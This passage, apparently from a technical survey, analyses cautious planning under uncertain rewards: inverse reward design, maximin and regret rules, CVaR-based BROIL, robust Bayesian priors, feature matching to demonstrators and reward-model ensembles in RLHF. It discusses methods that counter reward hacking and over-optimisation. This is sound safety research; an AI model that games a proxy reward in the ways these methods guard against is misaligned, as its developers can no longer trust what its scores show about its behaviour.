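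If the sample includes a candidate that penalises paper, the straight route's worst value is −53, and the robot takes the strip. But planning for the worst sampled candidate is weaker than a guarantee over the whole feasible set. Ten random draws will miss a candidate with a posterior probability of 5% about 60% of the time. A larger sample makes the robot more cautious, because for any given route, the worst of ten draws falls on average at about the ninth percentile of its possible values, and the worst of 100 at about the first.

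Taking the worst case at each step is more pessimistic, because a different candidate can be the worst one each time. Suppose a route spends one second on paper and one on cloth. One sampled candidate values paper at +10 and cloth at −10, and the other reverses those values. The route's total is zero under both candidates, but the step-by-step calculation gives −20. This is the same error as in the example of the chair the robot moved at midday.

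Even so, the step-by-step version avoided trouble much more reliably in the comparison that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran to choose a planner. They suspect it did so by compensating for a small sample. Suppose there are five unfamiliar materials, and each sampled candidate is equally likely to make each of them good or bad. With five samples, there is an 85% chance that every material is bad under at least one of them, which is enough for the step-by-step planner. The chance that at least one of the samples makes all five materials bad is 15%. A larger sample or better inference might remove this advantage, and the extra pessimism would then only hurt performance.

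### Where to put zero

Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at cautious planning failed completely, and he told AXRP that it took him a long time to find out why. Adding a constant to a reward function does not change behaviour over a fixed number of steps, so the posterior could not determine the constant, and the sampling algorithm let it drift at random. The planner was meant to judge a route by the candidate reward function under which it was worst, but it picked the candidate with the lowest constant instead.

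Moving the zero point reversed the maximin choice in the two-route example, and changing the units can reverse it too. Suppose option A is worth 10 under the first candidate and 1 under the second, while option B is worth 4 under the first and 3 under the second. The table also shows the minimax-regret choice for an agent that cannot randomise.

| How we write the numbers | A | B | Maximin choice | Minimax-regret choice |
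|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 or 1 | 4 or 3 | B | A |
| Relative to A | 0 or 0 | −6 or 2 | A | A |
| First candidate divided by ten | 1 or 1 | 0.4 or 3 | A | B |

Under each candidate, the same option is better in all three rows, so a person who always chose the better option would behave identically in each. But maximin switches from B to A when we measure both options relative to A. In general, a maximin agent that measures every option against one of them will pick that one unless another is better under every candidate. Measuring relative to A doesn't affect minimax regret. Dividing the first reward function by ten switches both rules, maximin from B to A and minimax regret from A to B.

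To fix the zero, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues choose a reference point and subtract its value $c_i$ from every total under candidate $i$. The planner then solves

$$\max_\xi \min_i\, \left[ w_i \cdot \phi(\xi) - c_i \right].$$

"Inverse Reward Design" tries three reference points. The simplest is the starting state. If every candidate reward function gives that state a value of zero, a robot that is unsure about every route tries to stay where it is. That keeps the woman's drawings safe, but she may not get her tea, and staying put would be a bad default for a car in moving traffic.

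Another choice is the average features of the behaviour the proxy produced in training. When the robot is unsure, it tries to reproduce the mixture of terrains that the designer saw and approved. In the study, it would look for a route that is mostly bare floor.

The last choice is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)}$ over all possible trajectories, which adjusts for how much reward is available under each candidate. When one trajectory is much better than the rest, this logarithm is close to the best achievable total, so the planner approximately minimises the largest regret. With the original numbers for A and B, the worst-case scores are −2.1 for A and −6.0 for B, and the largest regrets are 2 and 6.

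Using the training features as the reference point worked best in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a path much like those it took in training. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation. The designer must choose it even with a better algorithm, because it determines what the robot does when it doesn't know what to do. The units of reward are set separately by the value of $\beta$, which the Lavaland experiments assumed without measuring.

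### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If a test map contained a giant pot of gold that the designer had never thought of, the robot would go around it. The training maps contained neither lava nor this kind of gold, so the posterior does not distinguish their values, and the worst sampled value of each is low.

Minimax regret doesn't help here, because a robot that has to pick one route by this rule drives over the drawings. Its regret for doing so is 27 if paper is worth −10 a second, while its regret for taking the strip is 33 if paper is worth +10. The rule gives a missed gain the same weight as a loss of the same size. The reference point based on all trajectories leads to the same choice. Maximin protects the drawings only because it ignores possible gains, which is also why it passes up the gold. To avoid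 lava and still collect gold, the robot needs information that the proxy and the training maps don't contain.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, measured how much reward a robot loses through this caution while it is still learning, here from a simulated person's answers to questions. The robot moved around 12-by-12 grids. Some planners used the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards in each state, and others used the average reward minus 1 or 100 times its variance. Subtracting the variance once gave the best balance. While it was unsure, this planner still followed very safe routes with much lower rewards, and it caught up only when a planner that ignored risk had also become optimal. But when Liampas kept adding new features, the variance of the cautious planner's reward was almost half that of the planner that ignored risk during the period of greatest uncertainty.

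Liampas calls the tendency to ignore the goal for the sake of certainty "blindness to success", and warns that a heavy penalty on variance could even make a robot choose a certain harm. A lighter penalty can have the same effect. Suppose one action is worth −5 for certain and another is equally likely to be worth 6 or 14. The second has an average of 10 and a variance of 16, so subtracting the variance once gives −6, and the robot picks the first action even though it is dominated. A planner that ranks actions by their worst sampled reward would not make that choice here.

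Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the main remedy, and active inverse reward design later developed that idea. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead treats the proxy as correct by default. People compare the behaviour of a robot trained on the proxy with that of a reference policy, and the method corrects the proxy only for steps it scores too high. The method doesn't treat things as suspect just because they are unfamiliar. But someone has to see the bad behaviour before the method can correct it, so it suits simulations better than a first encounter with real lava. It also doesn't correct rewards that are too low, such as a zero for gold.

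*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens the learning updates wherever the proxy is likely to be wrong. Its stated goal is to minimise the average absolute gap between the proxy and the true reward over the states the agent visits. If the proxy scores both at zero, gold worth 10 is as bad as lava worth −10 by that measure. An agent that fully achieved the goal would avoid both, so the pot-of-gold objection applies to this method too.

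### When the true reward isn't among the candidates

Inverse reward design also fails if none of the candidates comes close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are linear in the features, and warned that the method would be unlikely to work if the robot described terrain by the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. Suppose the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. On a screen, yellow is red plus green, so any linear reward without a constant term must assign lava the target's value minus the grass's value. If the target is worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2, lava is worth 1.2, more than the target. Every candidate that assigns the target a higher value than grass also assigns lava a positive value, so planning for the worst of them offers no protection against lava.

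Adding features makes this less likely. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell described simulations in which a robot inferred a person's values from their orders. Irrelevant features did little damage, because the robot eventually ruled them out. Missing features could make it confidently wrong, and with enough of them missing it might disobey the first order. This suggests giving the robot too many features rather than too few. But a worst-case planner treats each extra feature left untested in training as another reason to avoid something, and more experience on the training maps won't rule that feature out. Adding features therefore also makes the robot go around more pots of gold.

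*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against all the rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, so the designer doesn't have to list candidate weights. The designer has to assume only that the written proxy and the true reward are correlated to at least a certain degree, which is easier to believe than that the true reward is linear in a particular list of features. But a correlation depends on the states used to calculate it, so a proxy can match the true reward perfectly on dirt and grass and still have an arbitrary value for lava.

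## Softening the worst case to recover performance

A worst-case planner rejects more plans as the number of features grows. Suppose a plan has ten side effects, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of being acceptable under every candidate reward function. Only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of such plans pass. With fifty side effects, about 0.5% pass. If the robot could tolerate doubt about up to one side effect in ten, 74% of the plans with ten and 62% of those with fifty would pass. Real side effects tend to be correlated, so more plans would pass than these figures suggest, but longer plans would still fail more often.

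In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) object that a robot that plans only for the worst case avoids any new patch of red flooring because it could be lava. They think the right amount of caution depends on the job. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but an unfamiliar floor pattern poses much less risk to a robot vacuum cleaner.

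### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Suppose the robot has ten equally likely candidates for the woman's values and must pick one of three plans for her tea. Under candidates 8 and 9, she cares about the drawings. Under candidate 10, she minds wheels on the strip by the wall, for no apparent reason.

| Plan | Value under candidates 1 to 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Worst | Average of the worst three | Average of all ten |
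|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive over the drawings | 11 | −4 | −12 | 11 | −12 | −1.7 | 7.2 |
| Take the strip | 8 | 8 | 8 | −10 | −10 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Wait at the door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maximin robot waits at the door because one candidate, number 10, rules out the strip. A robot that maximises the average over all candidates drives over the drawings. A robot that maximises the average over the worst 30% of candidates (CVaR) takes the strip, which is probably what most people would want.

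CVaR limits how much weight a candidate can have against a plan, but not how low the plan's value can be under that candidate. An implausible candidate can therefore still determine the robot's choice if it is extreme enough. If the strip were worth −17 under candidate 10, the strip's three worst values would average −0.3 and the robot would wait again. It would also wait if we narrowed the tail to the worst 20%.

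An alternative is value at risk, the cutoff where the tail begins. For the strip with a 30% tail, value at risk is 8 no matter how bad candidate 10 is. Brown and colleagues reject this measure because it doesn't account for rare catastrophes and finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard.

### Choosing how cautious to be

Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, maximises a weighted sum of the average and the CVaR:

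$$\max_\pi\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi, R)] + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi, R)].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from the robot's beliefs, $\psi$ measures how well the policy does under it, and the CVaR covers the worst $1 - \alpha$ of cases. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 shifts all the weight from the tail to the average. In the tea example with a 30% tail, the robot takes the strip unless $\lambda$ is above 0.79, in which case it drives over the drawings.

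For $N$ sampled reward functions with probabilities $p_i$, this becomes a linear program in the policy's visitation frequencies $u$:

$$\max_{u,\,\sigma,\,z}\; \lambda \sum_i p_i \psi_i(u) + (1 - \lambda)\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1 - \alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i \geq \sigma - \psi_i(u),\; z_i \geq 0,$$

where $u$ must also be achievable by some policy. The best $\sigma$ is the cutoff of the tail, and $z_i$ is how far the policy falls below it under candidate $i$. For the strip, $\sigma$ is 8 and the only shortfall is 18, under candidate 10, so the CVaR is $8 - 0.1 \times 18/0.3 = 2$, as in the table. On a laptop, Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes.

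The user also has to choose $\psi$. It can be the policy's total reward, or the difference between that total and the demonstrator's total under the same candidate. Brown and colleagues call the difference baseline regret, although it compares the policy with the demonstrator and not with the best available policy. Subtracting the demonstrator's total fixes each candidate's zero point, as the reference points did in inverse reward design. It does not fix the units, so Brown and colleagues scale every candidate's weights to length one. A different scaling convention could change which candidates end up in the tail.

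### Two experiments

In the first experiment, a factory's machines age through four stages, and at each stage the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing usually costs little, but the possible damage has a long tail that grows with the machine's age. There was no demonstrator, so Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions from a prior and computed the CVaR of total reward over the worst 1%.

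With $\lambda$ at 1, the best policy never replaced anything. With $\lambda$ at 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so at the second and third stages. In a factory with many machines, this means replacing parts in a share of the machines at those two stages, much as Manski's planner splits patients between treatments. Intermediate settings gave a frontier of policies on which the average can't rise without the CVaR falling. Along it, a small drop in the average allowed a large improvement in the tail.

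The example suits the method because protecting against bad outcomes is most valuable when losses are low on average but occasionally enormous. The worst 1% of 2,000 samples is only 20 reward functions, so the most cautious policies depended on a few extreme samples.

In the second experiment, a robot watched one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells with an exit in the corner. The demonstrator kept to white cells, which suggested that red was worse but didn't show how much worse. The robot then had to decide what to do in a part of the grid the demonstrator had never visited, where the shortest way out crossed red cells. Brown and colleagues again drew 2,000 reward functions, this time from a posterior, and took the CVaR over the worst 5%.

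| What the robot maximised | What it did in the unfamiliar part |
|---|---|
| Average total reward ($\lambda = 1$) | Took a shortcut through red cells |
| CVaR of total reward ($\lambda = 0$) | Took a shortcut through the red cell on the far right |
| CVaR relative to the demonstrator ($\lambda = 0$) | Avoided red completely |

A robot concerned only with the worst cases can still choose a path that crosses a red cell. Suppose the shortcut has two white cells and one red, the detour has six white, and the demonstration had seven white. Under one candidate, every cell has a reward of −0.7. Under another, white cells have a reward of −0.1 and red cells −1. The shortcut's totals are −2.1 and −1.2, and the detour's are −4.2 and −0.6, so the shortcut has the better worst case. Subtracting the demonstration's total under each candidate gives 2.8 and −0.5 for the shortcut and 0.7 and 0.1 for the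 detour, so the detour now has the better worst case.

The total-reward version gives too much weight to a candidate under which walking anywhere loses a lot of reward. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, describe the same problem for central banks. The worst case over losses tends to fall in states of the economy where every policy does badly, so it reflects losses that no interest rate can prevent. They recommend using regret instead, which excludes those unavoidable losses.

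BROIL beat two earlier methods, one that planned for the worst case and one that ignored risk, on both the average and the CVaR. Both earlier methods produced erratic policies because they tried to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell. But the comparison used the same posterior that BROIL had optimised, which gave BROIL an advantage. A fairer test would score the policies under a true reward function that the planner didn't know.

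### Larger problems and later tests

The linear program requires a finite list of states and known dynamics. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) introduced PG-BROIL, which needs neither. It runs the current policy, scores the same trajectories under every candidate, and finds the cutoff of the tail. It then adjusts the policy to earn more reward, with extra weight on the candidates in the tail. With $\lambda$ at 0.8 and a 5% tail, those candidates get six times as much weight per unit of probability as the others.

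In one test, a robot could reach its goal faster by crossing grey ground of uncertain value. Crossing was worth 50 with probability 40%, 40 with probability 30%, 0 with probability 20%, and −40 or −500 with probability 5% each. The average is 5, but the worst 10% of cases average −270. The robot crossed the grey ground when $\lambda$ was high and almost entirely avoided it when $\lambda$ was low. But the policy trained with $\lambda = 0$ had a worse average and a worse CVaR than the one trained with $\lambda = 0.2$. Javed and colleagues suspect that training became unstable because the method abruptly switches candidates in and out of the tail.

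In the next three tests, the robot had to infer the reward from a few comparisons of demonstrations. Javed and colleagues compared PG-BROIL with Bayesian REX, which learns the same kind of posterior but plans for the average reward under that posterior.

| Task | Result | PG-BROIL | Bayesian REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish | Pieces collected | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Collecting rubbish | Steps in the forbidden area | 0.1 | 1.2 |
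| Reaching with an arm | Steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 |
| Reaching with an arm | Steps in an unfamiliar area | 1.7 | 13.5 |

In the third task, the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and none of the five other methods scored above 1.7.

In the rubbish task, caution led the robot to do more useful work. The better demonstrations usually spent more time in the white area, so the average reward function gave about as much reward for being there as for picking up rubbish, and a robot that planned for that average had little reason to pick anything up. Many individual candidates gave the white area a negative value, and a robot that also had to do well under those could earn reward reliably only by collecting rubbish. The results are encouraging, but Javed and colleagues reported the best $\lambda$ for the rubbish and boxing tasks, and a user who doesn't know the true reward can't select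 it that way. The arm's scores at the target also varied by 60 to 70 steps, so the difference in those scores means little.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested CVaR planning more directly on 100 random grids of 64 squares, giving the robot five short demonstrations on each. They computed the posterior in three ways, planned for its average and its worst 10%, and scored the policies under the true reward and under the most accurate posterior. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100.

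| Posterior used for planning | What the robot maximised | True reward | Average under the accurate posterior | Worst 10% under the accurate posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but slow sampling | Average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Accurate but slow sampling | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| New fast approximation | Average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| New fast approximation | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
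| Older fast approximation | Average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| Older fast approximation | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With an accurate posterior, caution made little difference. With the new approximation, it lowered average performance by 17 points and improved the tail by less than one point. The older approximation was badly overconfident, and its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of the squares. With that approximation, CVaR turned a policy worse than random into a fairly useful one, though a better posterior helped much more than caution did.

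Bajgar and colleagues also scored the policy that was best under the true reward. Its worst 10% under the accurate posterior averaged −4.1, far below any of the cautious policies, because it freely entered squares the demonstrations had not covered. A robot that required a good worst-10% average would have rejected the policy the person wanted.

Language-model developers face a similar choice when they train a model against a reward model, which is a network fitted to people's comparisons of answers. Many train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of doing so are limits or approximations of one formula,

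$$\tilde{r} = -\kappa \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\kappa}\right].$$

A very large $\kappa$ gives the average score and a $\kappa$ near zero gives the lowest. Suppose eight reward models give an answer 10 and two give it 0. The average is 8, and the formula gives 5.9 when $\kappa$ is 5 and 1.6 when $\kappa$ is 1. A common shortcut subtracts the sample variance divided by $2\kappa$, which gives 6.2 and −0.9. The second figure is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR when very low scores are fairly common, but warn that every version depends on how well disagreement among the reward models indicates their errors.

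CVaR is also used in this field to protect users from answers that happen to be bad. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that average over the worst fraction of the answers a model might give, all scored by the same reward model. Because these methods rely on one reward model, they don't address uncertainty about values and don't protect users if that model is wrong about what they want.

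Researchers still use the plain worst case. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest reward across an ensemble. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports better worst-case performance and stability than earlier methods.

### Where the probabilities come from

All these averages need a probability for each candidate. Evidence can change the relative probabilities of candidates that predict different behaviour, but candidates that fit unlimited data equally well keep whatever relative probabilities they started with. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, separate the two parts. Let $\phi$ be everything that unlimited data would reveal and $\theta$ the full truth. Then

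$$P(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \int P(\theta \mid \phi)\, dP(\phi \mid \text{data}).$$

The data update beliefs about $\phi$ but never $P(\theta \mid \phi)$, the prior inside the feasible set.

In the tea example, all ten candidates fit the recordings of the bare floor equally well. With a 30% tail, the robot takes the strip if candidate 10's probability is below 13.3% and waits if it is higher. Another thousand recordings would not change that probability, and drawing 20,000 samples instead of 2,000 would only match the prior more closely.

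A posterior can also look more informative than the evidence behind it. In the poll with 20 silent people, every level of support from 60% to 80% is consistent with the answers. A uniform prior over that range gives a 90% interval from 61% to 79% even with unlimited data, and the narrowing comes entirely from the prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that in some economic models the prior supplies much of the apparent information. In its study of oil supply shocks, the data left only a narrow set of possibilities, and the prior mattered little.

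Bayesians reply that nobody can avoid a prior. The maximin robot that waits at the door chooses as though candidates 9 and 10 each had a probability of one half and the other eight were impossible. Under those beliefs, the strip is worth −1 on average, the drawings −0.5 and waiting 0. Nobody who knows about floors holds those beliefs, so it seems better to state a prior openly and let people criticise it. As with the medical treatments, this argument is strong where people have relevant experience. For things that nobody has encountered, a stated prior may be little more than a guess that no data will correct.

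Robust Bayesians use a set of priors instead. Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior for what the data can reveal and allow every possible prior inside the feasible set. They take no position on whether people should use one prior or many, and offer the method as a way to see which conclusions depend on the choice. But as a decision rule, it brings back the original complaint. Kitagawa and Martinalli point out that planning for the worst of these priors amounts to planning for the worst member of each feasible set and then averaging over what the data leave uncertain about $\phi$. The robot waits because one of the priors puts all its weight on candidate 10.

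Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) propose a smaller set of priors as a compromise in *Estimation under Ambiguity*. If the probability of candidate 10 could be anywhere from 1% to 12%, the robot with the 30% tail takes the strip under every prior in that range. If the probability could be as high as 20%, a robot that plans for the worst prior waits. Someone still has to justify the upper limit, but that is easier than justifying an exact probability.

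CVaR is a rule of this kind. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) uses an equivalent definition for uncertain outcomes, in which an adversary can multiply any probability by at most one over the tail fraction. With a 30% tail, the adversary can raise the probability of candidate 10 from 10% to 33%, but if that candidate had started at 1%, the adversary could raise it to only 3.3%. The prior therefore still limits how much weight a far-fetched candidate can get.

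Small sets of priors also cause difficulty when new evidence arrives. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, considers a planner deciding whether to approve a policy. The policy's average effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that. The planner also believes the target effect is zero on average, so the two possible averages are $-t$ and $t$ for some $t$ between 1 and 3. Always approving then has an expected effect of zero under every prior in the set.

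Now suppose the planner will see a test result that is right 90% of the time. After a bad result, the worst prior has $t = 3$ and the expected effect is −2.4. After a good result, the worst prior has $t = 1$ and the expected effect is 0.8. The two results are equally likely, so always approving now appears to lose 0.8 on average, although no single prior in the set implies any loss. This happens because the adversary switches priors between the two results, just as it switched reward functions between morning and afternoon when the robot moved the woman's chair.

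Lim proves that this kind of inconsistency disappears only for certain sets of priors, including the set of all priors inside the feasible set. For other sets, Lim recommends choosing a complete plan before the evidence arrives and judging it against one prior at a time. Such a plan is usually harder to compute, and the planner may no longer want to follow it once the evidence is in.

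## Staying close to a human baseline

The methods in the earlier sections need a list of plausible reward functions, and most also need a probability for each. A robot that achieves the same results as the woman needs neither. If she crosses the room in 23 seconds without touching the rug, and the robot does the same, it has done as well as she did by her own standards, provided that time and the rug are all she cares about.

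The proof takes two lines if her reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy $\pi$ is worth $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so the robot's policy and her policy $\pi_E$ differ in value by

$$w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E) = w \cdot [\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)],$$

and if the list of weights has length at most 1, then

$$\left| w \cdot [\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)] \right| \leq \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E) \rVert_2.$$

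If the feature expectations match exactly, the robot's total reward equals hers under every candidate reward function. If they match to within $\epsilon$, its total reward is within $\epsilon$ of hers.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning method on this fact. The guarantee doesn't depend on why the woman acts as she does, so it needs no behavioural model. The robot would still earn what she earns whether she is optimal, careless or mistaken.

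Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It plans for those weights, adds the resulting policy to its collection, and looks for new weights under which the expert beats everything in the collection. Once the widest margin is below $\epsilon$, it mixes the policies so that their average features come as close as possible to the expert's. The agent draws one policy from the mixture at the start and follows it throughout. The weights the algorithm tries needn't resemble the expert's values.

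On grids of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features, the agent came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Methods that copied the expert's actions directly needed far more. The formal guarantee also requires many more demonstrations than the agent needed in the experiment. With a discount rate of 0.99 and a largest possible total reward of 100, about ten million are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, a total within 1 of the expert's.

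### Doing better than the demonstrator

An agent that matches the demonstrator does no worse than the demonstrator, but also no better. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this ceiling by assuming that the designer knows which features are good and which are bad. They write every feature so that more of it is better, which makes all the weights zero or positive, and scale the weights to add up to 1. The agent then plays a game against an adversary who picks the weights:

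$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_w\; w \cdot [\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)].$$

The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the agent gains least over the demonstrator. So $v^*$ is the largest gain the agent can achieve on every feature at once. It is never negative, because the agent can always match the demonstrator and gain zero on each feature. It is positive if some policy is better than the demonstrator's on every feature.

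If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise listing it twice, once as it is and once with its sign reversed. Any gain on one version is then an equal loss on the other. If the designer does this for every feature, the agent can avoid a worst-case loss only by matching the demonstrator exactly, and no policy can guarantee an improvement.

To solve the game, their algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and plans for those weights. It then shifts weight towards the features on which the plan gained least and plans again. The number of rounds it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 100 doubles it. By their comparison, the earlier method's bound would grow about twentyfold.

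They tested both methods in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Demonstrator | What the demonstrator did | Feature matching | Syed and Schapire's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Top speed, 1.1 collisions a second | The same | Top speed, 0.5 collisions a second |
| Bad | Lowest speed, 2.23 collisions and 8 trips off the road a second | The same | Medium speed, no collisions, always on the road |
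| None | | Cannot run | Medium speed, no collisions, always on the road |

With the bad demonstrator, the agent could improve on all three features, so it was better under every possible set of weights. The fast demonstrator already drove at top speed, which the agent could not beat, so $v^*$ is zero. Collisions still fell, but the guarantee did not cover that improvement, and the agent still hit another car every two seconds. It could not slow down, because it would then do worse than the demonstrator under the candidate that rewards only speed. A reckless baseline can be worse than none, since an agent using the same method without any demonstrator drove at medium speed and hit nobody.

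Even a good expert can limit the agent's choices. In the two-route example, an agent that must never do worse than the expert has to take the expert's route, even though the other route has the better worst case.

### When matching fails

The feature-matching guarantee covers only the features on the list. If the list leaves out a part of the reward worth at most $e$ per step in either direction, each policy's total can be wrong by up to $e/(1-\gamma)$, so the robot may fall short of the woman by up to $2e/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $e$ at 0.01, that is only 0.2. Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, which is fair if the missing part is small. But if the robot's only features are total time and time on the rug, driving straight over the drawings takes 23 seconds with none on the rug, which matches the woman's usual crossing on both features.

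Adding paper to the list solves this problem but creates another. The woman spends 23 seconds of her crossing on bare floor and none on paper. With the drawings in the way, the robot has no route that matches those times, so it can only look for the closest one. The table is based on the assumption that the robot spends six of its 26 seconds on the strip by the wall.

| Features the robot counts | Distance from her crossing, over the drawings | Distance from her crossing, by the strip |
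|---|---|---|
| Bare floor, paper | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Open floor, paper, strip by the wall | 4.2 | 6.7 |

By the second line of the proof, these distances are also the largest amounts by which each route could fall short of her usual crossing. A robot that must pick one route takes the strip if it counts all bare floor as the same, and drives over the drawings if it counts the strip separately. Its choice therefore depends on the assumption about bare floor from the first section, which is now implicit in the list of features. If the robot may randomise and uses the first list, it gets the closest match by driving over the drawings two times in five, because short crossings then offset long ones in the average.

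Robots often can't match people because their bodies or sensors differ. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) also model this case as a game in which an adversary picks the reward. They prove that the agent's shortfall is at most $3/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance between the expert's behaviour and the closest behaviour the agent can achieve, plus a sampling error. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the distance is multiplied by 30. More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but not the distance.

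A near match can also mislead the agent during training. One of the paper's examples is a humanoid robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but can't get to that point. Such a robot learns little by practising from states that only the expert reaches. The paper shows that it learns more if it also practises from states that good policies within its abilities would reach, for instance by using recordings of less expert robots.

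The demonstrator may be a poor standard. Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of simulated driving in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. That demonstrator was in contact with another car about 12% of the time, and the agent that learned from it about 13%. The agent that learned from a careful driver almost never hit another car. The method copied both drivers equally well, as expected, since it had no information about which one had better values.

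People who are still learning are an intermediate case. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who repeatedly picks from the same options and whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a robot that always copies the person's latest choice loses at most 1 more in total than the person. If the woman loses 20 over 400 choices while she finds out where she likes to sit, the robot loses at most 21. A robot that matched her average over the whole recording would lose 0.05 per choice for ever. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably infer from such a learner's choices how much worse the other options are, so the robot can learn the best choice from her but not her reward function.

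### Mixing safe demonstrations

An agent that learns from several demonstrators can do things that none of them did and still have a safety guarantee. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider demonstrators who want different things but respect the same limits. Drivers at a crossroads may turn left or right, but they all keep their distance from other cars. The agent knows its own goal and has to infer the limits.

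This argument assumes that each limit caps the average total of some cost, and that the cost is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose two drivers' policies are within a limit, one with a cost of 4 and the other with a cost of 8. The limit must then be at least 8. A policy that picks between the two at random has an average cost between 4 and 8, so it is within the limit too. The same reasoning applies to every limit at once, and the agent doesn't need to know any of the costs or limits.

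The safe set therefore contains every policy whose feature expectations equal those of some mixture of the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside it, some collection of limits fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. With a single demonstration, the set contains only policies with the same feature expectations as that demonstration. The set grows when the demonstrators want different things, so variety among them helps, whereas a method that looks for one reward function would treat it as noise.

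The tests used 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and ten squares that had limits on how often the agent could visit them. Over 100 runs, the method consistently stayed within the limits, and its rewards approached the best safe level as it saw more demonstrations. Three methods that inferred rewards or penalties from the same demonstrations all broke the limits. An idealised imitator that reused the best demonstrated policy matched the new method at first, but became unsafe when the experimenters changed how reliably actions worked.

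In a driving simulator, the agent learned from cars turning left and right at a crossroads and then had to go straight. It stayed within the limits, but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. Sometimes the planning algorithm could not find a policy in the safe set, so the car stood still before the crossroads and earned no reward. The cars that relied on inferred rewards usually avoided crashes, but violated speed limits and safe distances when these hindered them.

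The guarantee depends on the features, as it does in exact matching. Suppose one person walks past the drawings half a metre from the left-hand wall and another walks past them at two and a half metres. If distance from that wall is the only feature, a robot that drives down the middle, over the drawings, has the same average distance as an even mixture of the two, so the method counts it as safe. The proof still holds, because no weighting of that distance can penalise damage to the drawings. The guarantee also assumes that every demonstrator was safe, so one reckless driver in the data can make reckless policies count as safe.

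### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Developers of language models use a baseline too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually begin with a model trained to imitate written answers, called the reference model or $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then train it against a reward model $\hat{r}$, fitted to people's comparisons of answers, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\hat{r} - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

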